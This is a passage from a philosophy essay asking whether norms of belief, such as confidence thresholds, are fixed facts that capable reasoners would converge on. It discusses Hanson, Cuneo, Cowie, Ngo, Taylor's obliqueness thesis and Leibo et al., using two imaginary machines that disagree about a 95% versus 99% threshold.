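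Hanson replies that there are two ways of escaping a norm. You can stop doing the activity that it governs, or you can point out that the norm has no force of its own, so that it doesn't really matter whether you break it. She sorts norms roughly as follows:

| Norms of | Can you escape them by stopping an activity? | Do they have force of their own? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | No |
| Etiquette | No | No |
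| Morality | No | Yes |
| Belief | Yes | Yes |

Enoch may be worried that people can escape constitutive norms by stopping the activity those norms govern. Hanson thinks this may be a problem for constitutivists about morality but not for constitutivists about belief, because people really can escape norms of belief that way. If Enoch's worry is instead that constitutive norms have no force, she answers that he has shown this only for chess.

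That is a fair reply to Enoch, but it does not help anyone choose between A and B. Hanson says that a constitutivist can accept the force of epistemic norms as a brute fact, and B could say the same about the force of ought*. Both machines also follow the norms she gives as examples, which are not to believe contradictions, not to engage in wishful thinking, and to believe what one has overwhelming evidence for when wondering about it. A and B disagree about whether 95% is enough, and the nature of belief doesn't seem to settle that. If Hanson is right, a machine might discover some core norms by studying what it is to consider a question, but those norms would probably be compatible with both thresholds.

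### Doubting every norm at once

Terence Cuneo argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that it is self-defeating to deny that there are any normative facts about belief (epistemic facts). He is responding to people who deny that there are moral facts. Like Garfinkel, he thinks the usual objections to moral facts apply equally to epistemic facts. But if there are no epistemic facts, nobody has any reason to believe anything, including that there are no moral facts. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument, because it defends something doubted by pointing out that the same objections would also count against something everyone accepts.

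Christopher Cowie answers in *Morality and Epistemic Judgement* (2019) that the two are not really alike. When people say that the evidence supports a conclusion, they may mean only that it makes the conclusion more likely, which places no demand on anyone. A doubter can therefore offer evidence against normative facts without claiming that people must respond to it. Hanson objects to the idea that epistemic norms have no force of their own. If they had none, she argues, people could break any of them without being at fault, but in fact this is true only of norms that require them to form a belief. A supporter of Cowie could reply that someone who believes a contradiction has gone wrong by epistemic standards, and that this is all we mean when we criticise him.

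Cuneo's argument works best against people who reject every norm of belief. It doesn't refute Clarke-Doane, who allows that there may be many epistemic facts and denies only that they settle what to believe. It also doesn't refute B, which can question whether to follow ought while relying on ought* the whole time.

### Would capable reasoners agree?

A and B are imaginary, and perhaps reasoners as capable as they are would always end up with the same standard. Richard Ngo doubted this in 2018. He used "realism about rationality" to describe an outlook on which intelligence is like momentum, which a simple equation can describe. A realist expects, for example, that there is an ideal decision theory and a correct degree of confidence in any claim given the evidence. Ngo thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness, which depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings.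 When a friend told him that accepting a contradiction in one's moral views was like accepting that 51 (3 × 17) is a prime number, Ngo replied that morality was more like having tastes in food.

By 2022 he was more sympathetic to realism and had a proposal for testing it. In *Science-informed normativity*, he asks how far people's normative views converge or diverge as their picture of the world improves. People once explained disease by curses, then by bad air, and now by bacteria. Ideas about reasoning can change similarly. For example, psychologists distinguish automatic from deliberate thinking, which suggests that "belief" covers more than one kind of state and that people need to restate their norms for belief. Realism about rationality would gain support if the restated norms became more alike and lose support if they became less alike.

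People could restate their norms in silly ways, so Ngo has to say which ways are reasonable. He suggests applying the same test to views about what is reasonable. If those views converge strongly, we can define "reasonable" by where they end up, but if they diverge strongly, he says, anything goes. Clarke-Doane would disagree with the last step, because he thinks people can settle how to reason even if no facts determine the answer.

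Ngo thinks the prospect of losing is one thing that pushes reasoners to converge. Suppose Ann is 70% confident that a treatment works and 50% confident that it doesn't. She should be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it works, and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she will spend $1.20 to win exactly $1. Ngo adds that such losses are harder to ignore in a bigger world. If your wealth grows by about 1% a year more than mine, you will be less than three times as rich as me after a century, but about 21,000 times as rich after a millennium.

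This is a good explanation of why capable reasoners might all come to obey the laws of probability, at least if they care about money or something like it. But A and B already obey those laws, so nobody can trap them with a pair of bets like Ann's. The prospect of losing would not lead them to the same threshold unless something in their world fixed how much they lose by holding a false belief.

Ngo's best guess in 2022 was that people would make some discoveries that greatly improved their understanding of rationality, and others that showed no complete account of it was possible, much as mathematicians have proved for arithmetic. He now says that he basically endorses something very close to the realism he once doubted, and that people should treat subjects such as ethics and sociology much more as they treat physics.

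Jessica Taylor, who argued that "is" requires "ought", expects capable reasoners to converge only in part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The opposite extreme is the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that a reasoner's values depend to some extent on its intelligence but need not end up the same as every other reasoner's.

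Her thesis is mainly about values, but she argues that beliefs and values are hard to separate. A gambler who gives a prize a 20% chance and values it at $50 will stake as much as one who gives it a 10% chance and values it at $100. She also cites logical induction, an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true before anyone has proved them. It runs a market in which computer programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Over time, the algorithm's probabilities become more consistent with one another. But some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and the probabilities for those can settle almost anywhere. Since it is hard to know in advance which statements these are, one can't neatly divide the algorithm's probabilities into those that will converge and those that won't.

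Norms of reasoning may well be like this. If so, capable machines would agree about deduction, coherence, and any other norm that reliably makes them do worse when they break it, but they could keep disagreeing about priors and thresholds.

Joel Leibo and colleagues are more sceptical in "Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt" (2025). They think much work on AI rests on the unstated axiom that rational agents talking under ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics. They consider this axiom optional and doubtful, and propose designing AI systems for a world in which people continue to disagree. Their subject is ethics, and norms of belief have an advantage over moral norms because people often find out that their predictions were wrong, though this advantage doesn't extend to questions whose answers nobody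 can check.

### What agreement would prove

Suppose every capable machine settled on B's threshold of 99%. This might be because their developers took away 99 points for each false statement and gave 1 point for each true one. If the developers had taken away 9 points instead, the machines would have settled on A's threshold. Their agreement would then be good evidence of how much the developers, or their customers, disliked errors, but not evidence that 99% was the right threshold.

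Even if the machines had started with different standards, learned separately and gained nothing by agreeing, we would want to know why they agreed. The philosopher Camil Golub suggests that ordinary normative argument could show that our claims about what people ought to do are true and a rival community's are false. This might mean that our claims are true because proper inquiry leads to them. Eklund replies that if all proper inquiry led to the same result, there would have to be some explanation. One possibility is that the world contains a fact that every inquirer detects, as ardent realists believe. Another is that the agreement comes from the role that "ought" plays in thought, in which case inquirers whose concepts had a slightly different role might reach a different result.

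On Clarke-Doane's view, people could accept that the machines agree and still ask what to do. If every machine followed ought, a philosopher could still describe the rival standard ought* and ask whether to follow it instead. The philosopher could just as easily ask this about ought if every machine followed ought*, so the question may be less idle than it seems.

Disagreement between the machines would not prove that there is no truth to find. One of them might be stuck, like the version of AIXI that never moved because it was almost certain that moving would end all reward forever.
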